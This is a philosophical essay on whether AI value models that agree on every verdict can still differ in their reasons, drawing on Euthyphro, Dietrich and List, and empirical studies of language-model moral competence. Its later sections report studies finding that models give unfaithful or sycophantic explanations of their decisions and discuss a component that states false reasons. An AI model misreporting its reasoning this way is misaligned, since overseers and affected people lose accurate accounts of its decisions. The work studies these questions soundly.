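In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for killing a labourer and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is. After some unsuccessful attempts, Euthyphro answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. He asks this without looking for a pious act that some god dislikes.

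Euthyphro replies that the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious. He also agrees that an act is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a thing is carried because someone carries it. Socrates points out that if being pious and being god-loved were the same, we could swap them in these two statements. The first would become the claim that the gods love pious acts because the acts are god-loved, which explains nothing. The second would become the claim that an act is pious because the gods love it, which Euthyphro has just denied. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has told him something true of piety, that the gods love it, but not what piety is.

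The argument applies even if the gods love exactly the pious acts in every possible world, because an act's piety would still explain their love, and not the reverse. Someone who thinks the concepts behind a value model's verdicts matter can argue in the same way. If a model approves of all the fair options and no others, it may do so because they are fair or because of some other feature that always accompanies fairness, and its verdicts are the same either way.

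A deflationist can accept all this, because a worshipper who wants to please the gods will do the same things whichever explanation is right. But an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the explanation can affect what someone would do. Theological voluntarists think that an act is ultimately right because it accords with God's will. Suppose a voluntarist also thinks that God is perfectly good and therefore wants us to maximise pleasure minus pain. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if someone convinced her that God wasn't good and wanted us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that torturing them was right, and the utilitarian wouldn't. If God is necessarily good, their theories agree about every possible choice, but the two people would still disagree if they both came to believe, falsely, that God wanted this. If they were value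 models, the claim about God would be an input, and they would lack full-input agreement because they respond to it differently.

### What makes an act right

Portmore makes a similar point about moral theories in reply to Dreier. He writes that moral theories "are in the business of specifying what makes acts right", so two theories that give the same verdict on every act are still rivals if they differ on what makes the acts right.

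Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, uses Portmore's point against philosophers who conclude from consequentializing that everyone is already a consequentialist, or that consequentialism has no content. He argues that both conclusions depend on an impoverished idea of a moral theory. Martin Peterson expresses this idea when he suggests thinking of a theory as "a device that attaches deontic predicates to acts", where deontic predicates are labels such as "right" and "forbidden". This is also a fair description of a value model. Baumann accepts this idea of a theory when the only aim is to check whether two theories agree, but he thinks it leaves out the explanations people want from a theory.

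Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism as the claim that right acts and acts that maximise the good always coincide. To make consequentializing as easy as possible, he deliberately leaves out the claim that acts are right *because* they maximise the good. Even so, he distinguishes constructing a consequentialist counterpart to a theory from converting the theory itself. If he hires someone to paint his red house blue, and they build a blue replica instead, his own house is still red. To convert the original theory, a consequentializer has to use "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximise. The theory then counts as consequentialist, but only because "good" has lost any independent meaning. A value model's score has just as little independent meaning if all we know is that the model picks the option with the highest score.

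Portmore adds that if sharing verdicts with a consequentialist counterpart made people consequentialists, sharing them with Kantian and contractualist counterparts would also make them Kantians and contractualists. This is absurd, because these theories give incompatible accounts of what makes acts right. Dreier avoids this problem by claiming only that the labels mark no real difference. Baumann considers Dreier's claim a more serious challenge than the claim that everyone is a consequentialist, and offers only a tentative argument against it.

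Dreier's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit fits some pairs of theories better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that what matters is the "active ingredients" and not what we call them. When water boils, the active ingredient is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, whichever scale we use to report it. The ban on lying and its consequentialist counterpart do seem to share an active ingredient, since both depend on whether the agent lies. The worst-off model and the total-minus-gap model don't obviously share one. One model's final score is always double the other's, as if they used different units, but they reach those scores by measuring different things. A better comparison might be a mercury thermometer and an electrical one that always give the same reading. Either can be used to tell the temperature, but a person repairing one needs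 to know which kind it is.

Moral philosophers who agree about what to do often disagree about why. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, whereas a consequentialist might say it is wrong because it is bad. A newer dispute concerns a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Suppose everyone agrees that you mustn't. Christopher Howard thinks the reason is that the sixth person has a kind of value that forbids using her as a mere means. He objects that consequentialists can reach the same verdict only by appealing to your preference not to do the killing yourself, which is a self-indulgent reason to let five people die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that this preference may come from a duty to respect the sixth person, so that her value is still the ultimate source of the verdict.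 Both sides assume that a theory can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and that doing so would be a fault.

### A formal account of reasons

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) gives a precise way to separate a theory's verdicts from its reasons. A context K is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] is the set of options available in it. A rightness function R records only the theory's verdicts, or deontic content, by assigning to each context K the set R(K) of options that are permissible there.

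An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why the context matters. A polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, the guest may take only the small one. No fixed ranking of the slices can reproduce these verdicts, because medium and small would have to tie in the first context and small would have to rank higher in the second. Both verdicts follow from the property of being the biggest slice on offer. Whether a slice has this property depends on the context, so Dietrich and List define properties as applying to pairs of an option and a context.

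They then define a reasons structure, which has two parts. The relevance function N assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter in it. The weighing relation, written ⊵ here, compares sets of properties, so that S ⊵ T means that S weighs at least as much as T. To find out whether an option a is permissible in K, we collect all the properties that a has in K and that also belong to N(K). This set is N(a, K). We do the same for the other available options and compare the sets. The permissible options are those whose set weighs at least as much as the set of every available option:

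R(K) = {a in [K] : N(a, K) ⊵ N(b, K) for every b in [K]}

For the polite guest, N(K) contains only the property of being the biggest slice on offer, and the guest ranks a slice without this property above one that has it. When all three slices are available, the guest therefore ranks the medium and small slices equally, and both above the large one. When the large slice is gone, the medium slice is the biggest on offer, so the guest ranks it below the small one.

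The two example models are even easier to describe in this way, because the same properties matter in every context. For the worst-off model, N(K) contains all properties of the form "the smaller amount is m", where m is a number. Every distribution has exactly one of these properties, and

{smaller amount is m} ⊵ {smaller amount is n} exactly when m ≥ n.

For the total-minus-gap model, N(K) contains all properties of the forms "the total is t" and "the gap is g". Every distribution has one property of each form, and

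{total is t, gap is g} ⊵ {total is u, gap is h} exactly when t − g ≥ u − h.

To show that the two structures entail the same R, take any two distributions a and b. Let a have smaller amount m, total t and gap g, and let b have smaller amount n, total u and gap h. The total minus the gap is always twice the smaller amount, so t − g = 2m and u − h = 2n. Then t − g ≥ u − h exactly when m ≥ n, so a weighs at least as much as b in one structure exactly when it does in the other. R(K) depends only on these comparisons, so it is the same for both models in every context. For example, if the options are (9, 6), (5, 5) and (20, 5), both structures permit only (9, 6). If (9, 6) is unavailable, both permit either of the others.

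The structures explain this tie between (5, 5) and (20, 5) differently.

| Distribution | Relevant properties in the worst-off model | Relevant properties in the total-minus-gap model |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | smaller amount is 5 | total is 10, gap is 0 |
| (20, 5) | smaller amount is 5 | total is 25, gap is 15 |

The worst-off model rates the two distributions equally because the worst-off person has the same amount in both. The total-minus-gap model rates them equally because the difference in total and the difference in gap cancel out. Two people who reasoned like these models would both be happy to toss a coin, but for different reasons. The first would think that the extra 15 units for the better-off person were irrelevant. The second would think that they were a real benefit, cancelled by an equally large increase in inequality.

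This weakens the support that the deflationary view gets from Jackson's argument that necessarily coextensive predicates pick out a single property. That argument may apply to the verdicts, but it doesn't apply to the properties that lead to them, which are not coextensive. Both (9, 6) and (15, 0) have a total of 15, but only (9, 6) has a smaller amount of 6. So even someone who thinks that being equilateral and being equiangular are the same property of triangles should accept that the two models use different properties to reach their verdicts.

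A deflationist could respond with a third model that combines the total and the gap, so that its only relevant properties have the form "the total minus the gap is s". The property "the total minus the gap is 12" applies to exactly the same distributions as "the smaller amount is 6", so it is much harder to tell whether this model has different reasons from the worst-off model or the same reasons in different words. Dietrich and List treat a property as a basic object that has an extension. This allows two properties to have the same extension, but it doesn't settle when two descriptions with the same extension name different properties.

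### Verdicts that fit more than one set of reasons

Dietrich and List call the general phenomenon the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". A complete list of a theory's verdicts often fits more than one reasons structure, so we can't tell from the verdicts which structure produced them. Derek Parfit argued, for example, that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism largely agree about what to do, and compared them to climbers going up the same mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List think underdetermination is real whether or not Parfit was right about these three theories.

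Dietrich and List compare it to a problem in the philosophy of science that they trace to Quine, in which different theories explain all the same observations. In Newton's physics, for instance, a universe at rest in absolute space would look exactly like one moving through it at a constant speed. Instrumentalists, who think a scientific theory's main job is to fit the observations, think the choice between two such theories matters little. Scientific realists think at most one of them is true. Dietrich and List consider Dreier's position the ethical equivalent of instrumentalism, and argue that anyone who considers moral reasons significant should reject it.

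The comparison with science doesn't clearly favour the people who care about reasons. In an earlier article on Parfit, Baumann points out that philosophers of science have traditionally used underdetermination to argue against realism. Physicists eventually dropped absolute rest from their theories, and few people think they lost an explanation by doing so. If no verdict could favour one set of moral reasons over another, a sceptic might conclude there is no fact about which set is correct.

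This sceptical argument is weaker when it concerns value models. Perhaps nothing makes either the worst-off theory or the total-minus-gap theory the true account of why (9, 6) is better than (5, 5). But people can examine the parts of a working value model, and an engineer who opened the worst-off model would find a comparison of two numbers and no calculation of a total. Such evidence can reveal which reasons structure the model uses, even though its verdicts don't.

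Some differences between reasons structures look like differences in notation. Ethical egoists think that each person should do what is best for herself. In one structure that Dietrich and List give for egoism, the relevant properties depend on who is choosing, so only Ann's welfare is relevant when Ann chooses and only Bob's when Bob chooses. In another, the same properties, of the form "the agent's own welfare is w", are relevant for everyone. Hardly anyone would consider these two versions of egoism different moral outlooks. Dietrich and List also prove that any reasons structure in which different properties matter in different contexts has a counterpart with the same verdicts in which the same properties always matter. People who care about reasons therefore need to say which differences in reasons structure are important.

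### When a lookup table counts as a set of reasons

Suppose someone could list the worst-off model's verdict for every context and build a new model that just looked up the answer in this lookup table. If any property at all can be relevant, the new model has a reasons structure, even though most people would say it had no reasons for its verdicts.

The trick uses properties such as "being option a in context K", each of which applies to a single option in a single context. If all of these properties are relevant, and {being a in K} weighs at least as much as {being b in K} whenever the table lists a as permissible in K and b is available there, then the structure entails every verdict in the table. The same method works for any table, including one filled in by tossing coins. The only explanation it gives for why (9, 6) is permissible when the alternative is (5, 5) is that it is (9, 6) in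 a choice between (9, 6) and (5, 5).

Dietrich and List call such a structure gerrymandered and unilluminating. They conclude that we have to decide which properties are admissible as reasons before we can usefully ask whether a set of verdicts has a reason-based representation. They suggest that we might admit only properties that are natural, simple or salient to humans, but they don't choose between these criteria.

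Moral philosophers have faced the same problem with theories that consist of lists. Benjamin Sachs suggested writing one instruction for each verdict, such as "DON'T kill Jones", to show that consequentialist theories have non-consequentialist counterparts. Shelly Kagan calls this kind of list a shopping list. Baumann objects that a moral principle has to be applicable in more than one situation. A list-maker can technically get round this objection by replacing the names with descriptions so detailed that each fits only one situation. She can also merge some entries by, for example, writing a single rule against torture for its own sake if the original theory never permits it. But a single rule can't replace the entries about lying if the theory forbids some lies and requires others, so most of the list can't be shortened.

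A requirement of generality therefore excludes "being option a in context K" but allows properties that are nearly as bad, such as "being option a in context K or option b in context L". Simplicity doesn't provide a firm limit either, because it depends on the language we start with. In a language with a word for the smaller of two numbers, the worst-off model has the simpler formula. In a language that has only addition, subtraction, division and absolute value, the smaller amount has to be written as ((x + y) − |x − y|)/2, so the total-minus-gap model is simpler. A requirement of naturalness would exclude consent and broken promises, because the best candidates for natural properties are those that feature in physics, like mass and charge.

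Salience to humans fits the purpose of alignment better, since people want to be able to follow and check what a value model does. On a reasonable version of this test, a property is admissible only if it applies across many different cases and people can tell whether a new option has it without already knowing the verdict. The smaller amount, the total and the gap all pass. The entries in a lookup table fail, and so does Jackson's enormous predicate that joins the descriptions of all the right acts. Because the test depends on human abilities, it would be a strange limit on what could make an act right. It is less arbitrary as a limit on which reasons people could learn from a model or dispute.

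A limit on admissible properties still doesn't determine which of them a particular model uses. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz illustrates this with someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a structure in which only cup colour is relevant predicts the same preference. Schwarz thinks Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes one property relevant and not the other. They could say that the relevant properties are the person's reasons, but then they couldn't use relevant properties to explain what reasons are.

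We could find out what the coffee drinker cares about by switching the cups, but no such test exists for two models that agree on every choice. Schwarz tentatively suggests that a reason is a feature that makes an option better or worse than an otherwise similar option without it. By this standard, the total is a reason in the worst-off model too. The distributions (9, 6) and (8, 5) have the same gap but different totals, and the worst-off model ranks the one with the larger total higher. Any test based only on rankings will identify the same reasons in both models, because they rank all options alike. To tell them apart, we have to look at what each one computes to reach its verdict.

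Schwarz also distinguishes ordinary reasons from the things that ultimately matter, which helps the deflationist. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a reason, but what you ultimately care about is staying dry. Dietrich and List's structures contain only the things that ultimately matter, while many of the reasons people give every day are facts like the rain. If a charity sends money to a village because its well has run dry, the dry well is a reason because it suggests that the money would help people who are badly off. Since the worst-off and total-minus-gap models always rank outcomes the same way, any evidence that an outcome is better according to one model is also evidence that it is better according to the other. Two value models could therefore share very many ordinary reasons and differ only on why the outcome is good.

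### "Because" and "is a reason for"

The Euthyphro argument relies on a general feature of the word "because", which is that explanation usually runs in one direction. Necessary coextension is different. If all possible As are Bs and all possible Bs are As, it makes no difference which we mention first. Aristotle noticed that if there is a man, then the statement that there is a man is true, and vice versa. Yet the man's existence explains why the statement is true, but not the other way round. If we know only which things necessarily go together, we can't work out which explains the other.

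The phrase "is a reason for" seems to be just as sensitive. The fact that a drug would relieve Ann's pain is a reason to give it to her. The fact that the drug would relieve Ann's pain and 7 is prime holds in exactly the same possible worlds, but it is an odd reason to offer, because half of it has nothing to do with Ann. If necessarily equivalent facts were always equally good reasons, we could add irrelevant necessary truths to any reason without making it worse, and we couldn't criticise anyone for citing them. So a complete account of someone's reasons needs hyperintensional distinctions.

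The deflationary reply is that these distinctions belong to our descriptions, not to what we are describing. "It is a vixen because it is a female fox" sounds right and the reverse sounds wrong, even though "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same thing. What counts as a good explanation also depends on the listener. A carpenter who has measured the sides of a frame may want to know why its angles are equal, while one who has measured the angles may want to know why its sides are. If explanations vary like this with what people know, at least some of their direction comes from us.

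The reply is fairly convincing when applied to the claim that (9, 6) is better than (5, 5) because the worse-off person gets more. One could equally say it is better because the total rises by more than the gap. The algebra gives no reason to treat either explanation as deeper, although a person's moral convictions might. But the reply doesn't cover the claim that the worst-off model output (9, 6) because 6 is greater than 5. That claim is about what caused the output, and rewording it won't make it true of a model that added and subtracted instead.

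Even if all hyperintensional distinctions belong to our descriptions rather than to the world, people need descriptions to give each other reasons, and they often act on what they hear. Two descriptions can therefore have different practical effects without any further difference in the world. The deflationist's dilemma remains, because a difference can affect people only through some output, a change to the model, or someone inspecting its workings.

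### Credit for acting well

A familiar example of doing the right thing for the wrong reason comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper's conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because he doesn't act from duty. Julia Markovits has a less demanding view, on which an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper fails this test too, since the fair price is presumably right because of something about his customers, not his profits.

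We distrust the shopkeeper partly because we suspect he would cheat a customer if he could get away with it. That suspicion concerns a case in which he would act differently, so it doesn't bear on models that agree on every case. Suppose instead that cheating could never profit him and that he would charge the fair price in every possible situation. His customers would be as safe with him as with a shopkeeper who cared about them, but most of us would still give him less credit. Conversely, a devoted doctor who misreads a label deserves credit for her motives but is still dangerous to her patient.

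Credit for acting well is therefore separate from safety. It depends on an agent's motives, and a value model may not have motives. People can want a system that makes the right decisions and explains them properly without wanting to admire it.

Opponents of the deflationary view must establish four practical claims to show that concepts matter for alignment. The first is that people need a true explanation of the decisions that affect them, and that a model with the right verdicts may lack the concepts to provide one. The second is that a system's response to a moral argument depends on the concepts it uses. The third is that when people correct a system by stating a reason, the correction will extend to the right further cases only if the system shares the concept behind that reason. The fourth is that a concept which matches a human value concept on its own may stop matching it when people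 combine it with other concepts.

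## Explaining a decision to the people it affects

Suppose a charity uses a value model to choose between two ways of helping Ann and Bob. One gives Ann 9 units of welfare and Bob 6, and the other gives them 5 each. The model picks (9, 6), and Bob asks why. If the charity uses the worst-off model, it can truthfully tell him that the model picked the option in which the worse-off person gets more. If it uses the total-minus-gap model, it can truthfully tell him that the larger total outweighed the gap.

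The charity could also tell Bob that he and Ann both get more under (9, 6). This is a good reason for the choice, although neither model checks whether everyone gains. Bob's question is ambiguous. He may want a justifying explanation, which gives facts that support choosing (9, 6), or a reporting explanation, which describes how the model picked it.

An explanation can justify a decision without accurately reporting how it was made, and vice versa. "The worse-off person gets more" justifies picking (9, 6) whichever model the charity uses, but it accurately reports how only one of the models made that choice. If a clerk had tossed a coin, "it came up heads" would be an accurate report but would not justify the choice.

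### What appeals, audits and trust require

People tend to want explanations most when a decision goes against them. Say the charity picks (5, 5) over (12, 4), so Ann gets 7 fewer units. The worst-off model ranks (5, 5) higher because the worse-off person gets 5 instead of 4. The total-minus-gap model ranks it higher because (12, 4) would raise the total by 6 but the gap by 8.

Ann can appeal on the facts. Both models would reverse their verdict if she showed that Bob would get 6 under the first option, because the choice would then be between (12, 6) and (5, 5). Neither would reverse it if she showed that she would get 20 instead of 12. To prepare her appeal, she needs to know which facts could change the decision, and these are the same for both models because they agree on every choice. An accurate report of the total-minus-gap calculation might even mislead her. She might hear that the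 total counted and collect evidence that she would gain more than the charity thought, but any extra gain for her would raise the total and the gap equally and so leave the result unchanged. The justification that mentions only the worse-off person would help her more.

She might instead appeal on principle and argue that the charity shouldn't take 7 units from her to give Bob 1. The people who run the charity would then have to justify the ranking itself, and a description of the model's arithmetic wouldn't help them do that.

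Ann needs a report if she suspects that the real reason for the decision was bad. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court accepted that the government could lawfully ask about citizenship in the census. It still sent the decision back, because the government's stated reason, that the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. The Court treated the explanation as a report and found it false. Courts have a good reason to care whether such explanations are true, since officials who hide their aims may decide other cases badly. That reason is much weaker for a value model whose verdicts are right in every case.

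Auditors can check a sample of the charity's decisions against its policy without an explanation from the model, because they can work out for themselves what the worse-off person gets. But they need a true explanation if they also want to trace the cause of an error or predict what the model will do outside the sample. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that justifications with no connection to decisions become a "fabricated paper trail".

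For example, suppose the charity's records list the total separately, the total-minus-gap model reads it from there, and someone has typed 12 instead of 15 for (9, 6). The model scores that option at 12 − 3 = 9 and wrongly picks (5, 5), which scores 10. An auditor who believes the model compares what the worse-off person gets will check the 6 and the 5, find both correct, and not know what went wrong. If she had been told that the model uses the total, she would have known to check it.

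A deflationist will point out that the worst-off model would have handled this record correctly, so the two models don't agree on every input. That is right if faulty records count as inputs. The auditor needs a report because failures like this are possible. Assuming that the models always agree removes that need only by ruling out such failures.

Trust also comes in two forms. To rely on the model to choose well, Bob mostly needs evidence about its verdicts. If he also wants to take its word for things, including how it makes decisions, he needs its reports to be true.

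### Attaching the human reason to the verdict

A deflationist could supply the explanations separately. The total-minus-gap model still makes the choices, and developers add a component that takes the options and the verdict and produces the reason a human would give. If the humans care about the worse-off person, the component finds the smaller amount in each option and produces, for instance, "(9, 6) is better because the worse-off person gets 6 instead of 5."

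The total-minus-gap score is always twice the smaller amount, so the model ranks one option above another only when the worse-off person gets more in it, and ranks two options equally only when the worse-off person gets the same in both. The reason the component gives is therefore always true and always justifies the verdict. Ann and Bob can check each explanation against the numbers and use it in an appeal.

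It works only because the agreement is exact. A model that subtracted half the gap would score (12, 4) at 16 − 4 = 12 and (5, 5) at 10, so it would pick (12, 4), where the worse-off person gets less. The component would then have to contradict the verdict or misstate the amounts. With a model that agrees with people only most of the time, the component would have the same problem wherever the model and people disagreed.

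A component like this would also be much harder to build for ordinary moral decisions. In the example, anyone can see the human reason from the numbers. If the decision is whether to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger, the component has to work out which features of the situation matter to people, because many different reasons could lead to the same verdict. Working that out is most of what a value model with human concepts does, so developers who had such a component could probably use it to make the decisions instead of the other model.

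The deflationist can reply that defending a given answer is often easier than finding one, just as following a proof is easier than discovering it. Even so, the system as a whole now contains the human concepts. The deflationist has shown that the part that chooses doesn't need them, but not that the system can explain its decisions to people without them.

The explanation "The model picked (9, 6) because the worse-off person gets more" is false as a report of how the model decided, because the model chose by subtracting the gap between the two people's amounts from their total. An engineer could delete the component that supplies this explanation, or make it give a different one, without changing any verdict.

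### What a false report costs if the verdicts are right

Developers could avoid the falsehood by limiting the component to statements about what justifies a choice. But Bob might ask the system whether it added up the total before choosing. The true answer is yes for the total-minus-gap model and no for the worst-off model. If both systems answer truthfully, they give different outputs to the same input and so lack full-input agreement. If both say yes or both say no, one answer is false. They can agree without saying anything false only by avoiding the question, for example by saying that they can't describe how they choose.

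Even if two systems give the same output to every input, the same sentence can be true when one produces it and false when the other does. One system would then deceive Bob and the other wouldn't, though he couldn't find out which by asking them questions. This is awkward for the deflationist, who argued that a difference between two such systems can't make anyone better or worse off.

It is hard to say how much this matters. Under either system, Bob gets the same welfare, has the same grounds for appeal, and would act the same way. He loses only a true belief about how the charity's system works, and philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can be bad for someone who never suffers from it and never finds out.

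When people lie about their reasons, the true reasons are often insulting. An employer who rejects an applicant because of his accent but cites his poor exam results has wronged him, even if the results were reason enough. Subtracting a gap from a total, as a model might, does not seem insulting in this way. People also give false reports in good faith. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right and then explained their choice by its quality. We often accept a colleague's decision because she gives a good reason for it, without knowing whether she decided for that reason.

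If the verdicts can't be wrong, then a false report is dishonest to the people affected but does them little other harm. A true report is useful mainly when a verdict might be wrong, and outside invented examples nobody can rule that out. A patient whose hospital uses a value model to allocate organs has good reason to want a true report, because neither she nor the hospital knows that the model is right in every case.

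### Moral performance and moral competence

Nobody has tested two language models that are known to agree on every moral case. Researchers have studied models that sometimes agree with people, and asked whether good verdicts come with good reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) write in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of models' moral competence have focused on whether the models match human judgments.

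Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues criticise this approach in a 2026 article in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well by imitating moral discussions in its training data. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling such imitation from competence.

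They propose testing for competence with new questions that the model can't have memorised, and with many versions of each question. Some changes should affect the verdict, since lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. The verdict should stay the same if the lie moves from a Monday to a Tuesday, or if an open question becomes multiple choice. Models have given opposite answers to the same question in different formats.

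These tests catch an imitator by finding a case that it gets wrong, so they couldn't distinguish the worst-off model from the total-minus-gap model. They may not need to, because competence in this sense requires good reasons, which may differ from the ones people use. Total welfare and inequality are both morally relevant, so the total-minus-gap model arguably counts as competent even if people judge the same cases by thinking about the worse-off person.

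Haas and colleagues give two reasons to care about competence. First, it is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. This reason no longer applies if we already know that every verdict is right. Second, people will trust a model more if they can see how and why it responds to a moral scenario. A true report of how and why it does so would still serve this purpose when every verdict is right.

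In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. They gave 12 short scenarios from published datasets to six language models and to 22 members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each scenario. A separate group of 590 people then compared pairs of answers on each skill.

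The researchers used these comparisons to give each model a strength β, with the human answers set at 0. A model's estimated chance of beating the human answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). For spotting relevant features, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, or about a 58% chance of beating the human answer. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five skills.

For a second experiment, the group prepared 12 unpublished scenarios, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than members of the public at identifying which features mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a β of −0.35, or about a 41% chance of beating the human answer. None of the models differed significantly from the public at explaining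 why the chosen features mattered, and the philosophers did no better than the public on any measure.

All six models are now several generations old, and the judges may have reacted to style as well as substance. But the result suggests that a system can give good reasons for the features it picks out and still miss others that matter. That would be a serious weakness in a component that had to find the human reason for a decision in a messy situation. The study measured how good the answers looked to other people, so it is evidence about justification, not about what produced the answers.

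### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence, so they lead to different conclusions about models. One example is a dispute over *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things good reasoning should avoid. Another language model reads the tested model's written thinking and decides which criteria it meets.

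The benchmark is meant to be neutral between verdicts. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. One set averaged 0.53 and the other 0.55, where a perfect argument would score 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark can thus give similar marks to good reasoning for opposite verdicts. Two value models with identical verdicts may differ in the quality of their reasoning, and a method that grades reasons separately from verdicts is at least the right kind of tool for comparing them.

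On average, the thinking of 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about integrating moral considerations logically. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, a similar contrast.) In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one. The researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the scores measure only the reasons a model writes down, and a model with a low score may still have had good reasons.

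*MoReBench* also provides weak evidence on whether a model's thinking resembles the answer it gives to the user. Scores for the thinking and the answer had a correlation of 0.47 when adjusted for length and 0.21 when not, and neither was statistically significant. For many commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the thinking.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The experts listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis, which nobody would expect to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too. Across 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the experts' lists. The same models' open-ended answers had scored between 68 and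 72 out of 100.

The models' lists also included many considerations that the experts left out. Even in 100 cases chosen because the experts' lists seemed most distinctive, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' lists and 2,542 found only in the experts'. They concede that some of the extra points, such as advice to distinguish facts from assumptions, may not be moral considerations at all.

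They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 propose rewrites of these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review them, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that benefited, which is a slight concern.

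Zhu and Lazar make a good case that low scores on *MoReBench* don't prove that models reason badly, but their own measure may be too easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model whose open-ended answers scored only 53.5, captured 86.2% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A model can also list every relevant consideration without using any of them to reach a verdict, and Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. The results are still encouraging for the deflationist, because if current models can list most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant, a component that justifies verdicts in human terms may be feasible.

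### Whether stated reasons fit the choice

A justification is no use if it supports a different choice from the one the model made. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this failure in 13 language models. They collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, using three styles of prompt. Other language models sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

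The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. Stated reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly appealed to high principles while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages, a pattern they call moral decoupling. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both of which had special training in reasoning.

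The evidence for decoupling is not very strong. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can choose different sides of a dilemma, so it is unclear how an action can belong to a stage. The researchers also acknowledge that the judges were language models trained similarly to the models they judged. At most, the study shows that some models give reasons that fit their choices badly. By contrast, the component attached to the total-minus-gap model gives reasons that fit every choice, but those reasons play no part in producing the choices.

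### Whether stated reasons report the process

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that language models explain themselves faithfully. The models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, being asked for an explanation may change the decision, and a tendency to please the user can produce a coherent but misleading explanation. The paper also cites evidence from Bogaert and colleagues (2025) that models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations. Kasat and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, which found that even models trained to reason step by step often write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answers.

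More recent results are less discouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight in a moral dilemma and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which gives some idea of what it would do in similar dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

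*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a different test. A model explained its output by editing the input in a way that should change that output, and the researchers checked whether the output changed. Larger models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.87), and their edits overlapped more with the evidence people had picked out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a less consistent relationship with size, with clear improvement in one family of models and no clear trend among commercial ones.

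Both tests provide useful evidence about models that nobody fully understands, but neither could expose the false report about the total-minus-gap model. Someone who believes that this model compares what the worse-off person gets will predict all of its verdicts correctly. A report from the component that (9, 6) would have lost to (5, 5) had Bob received only 4 would also be true, since (9, 4) scores 13 − 5 = 8 against 10. The tests check whether a reason sorts cases the same way the model does, so a false reason that sorts them the same way will pass.

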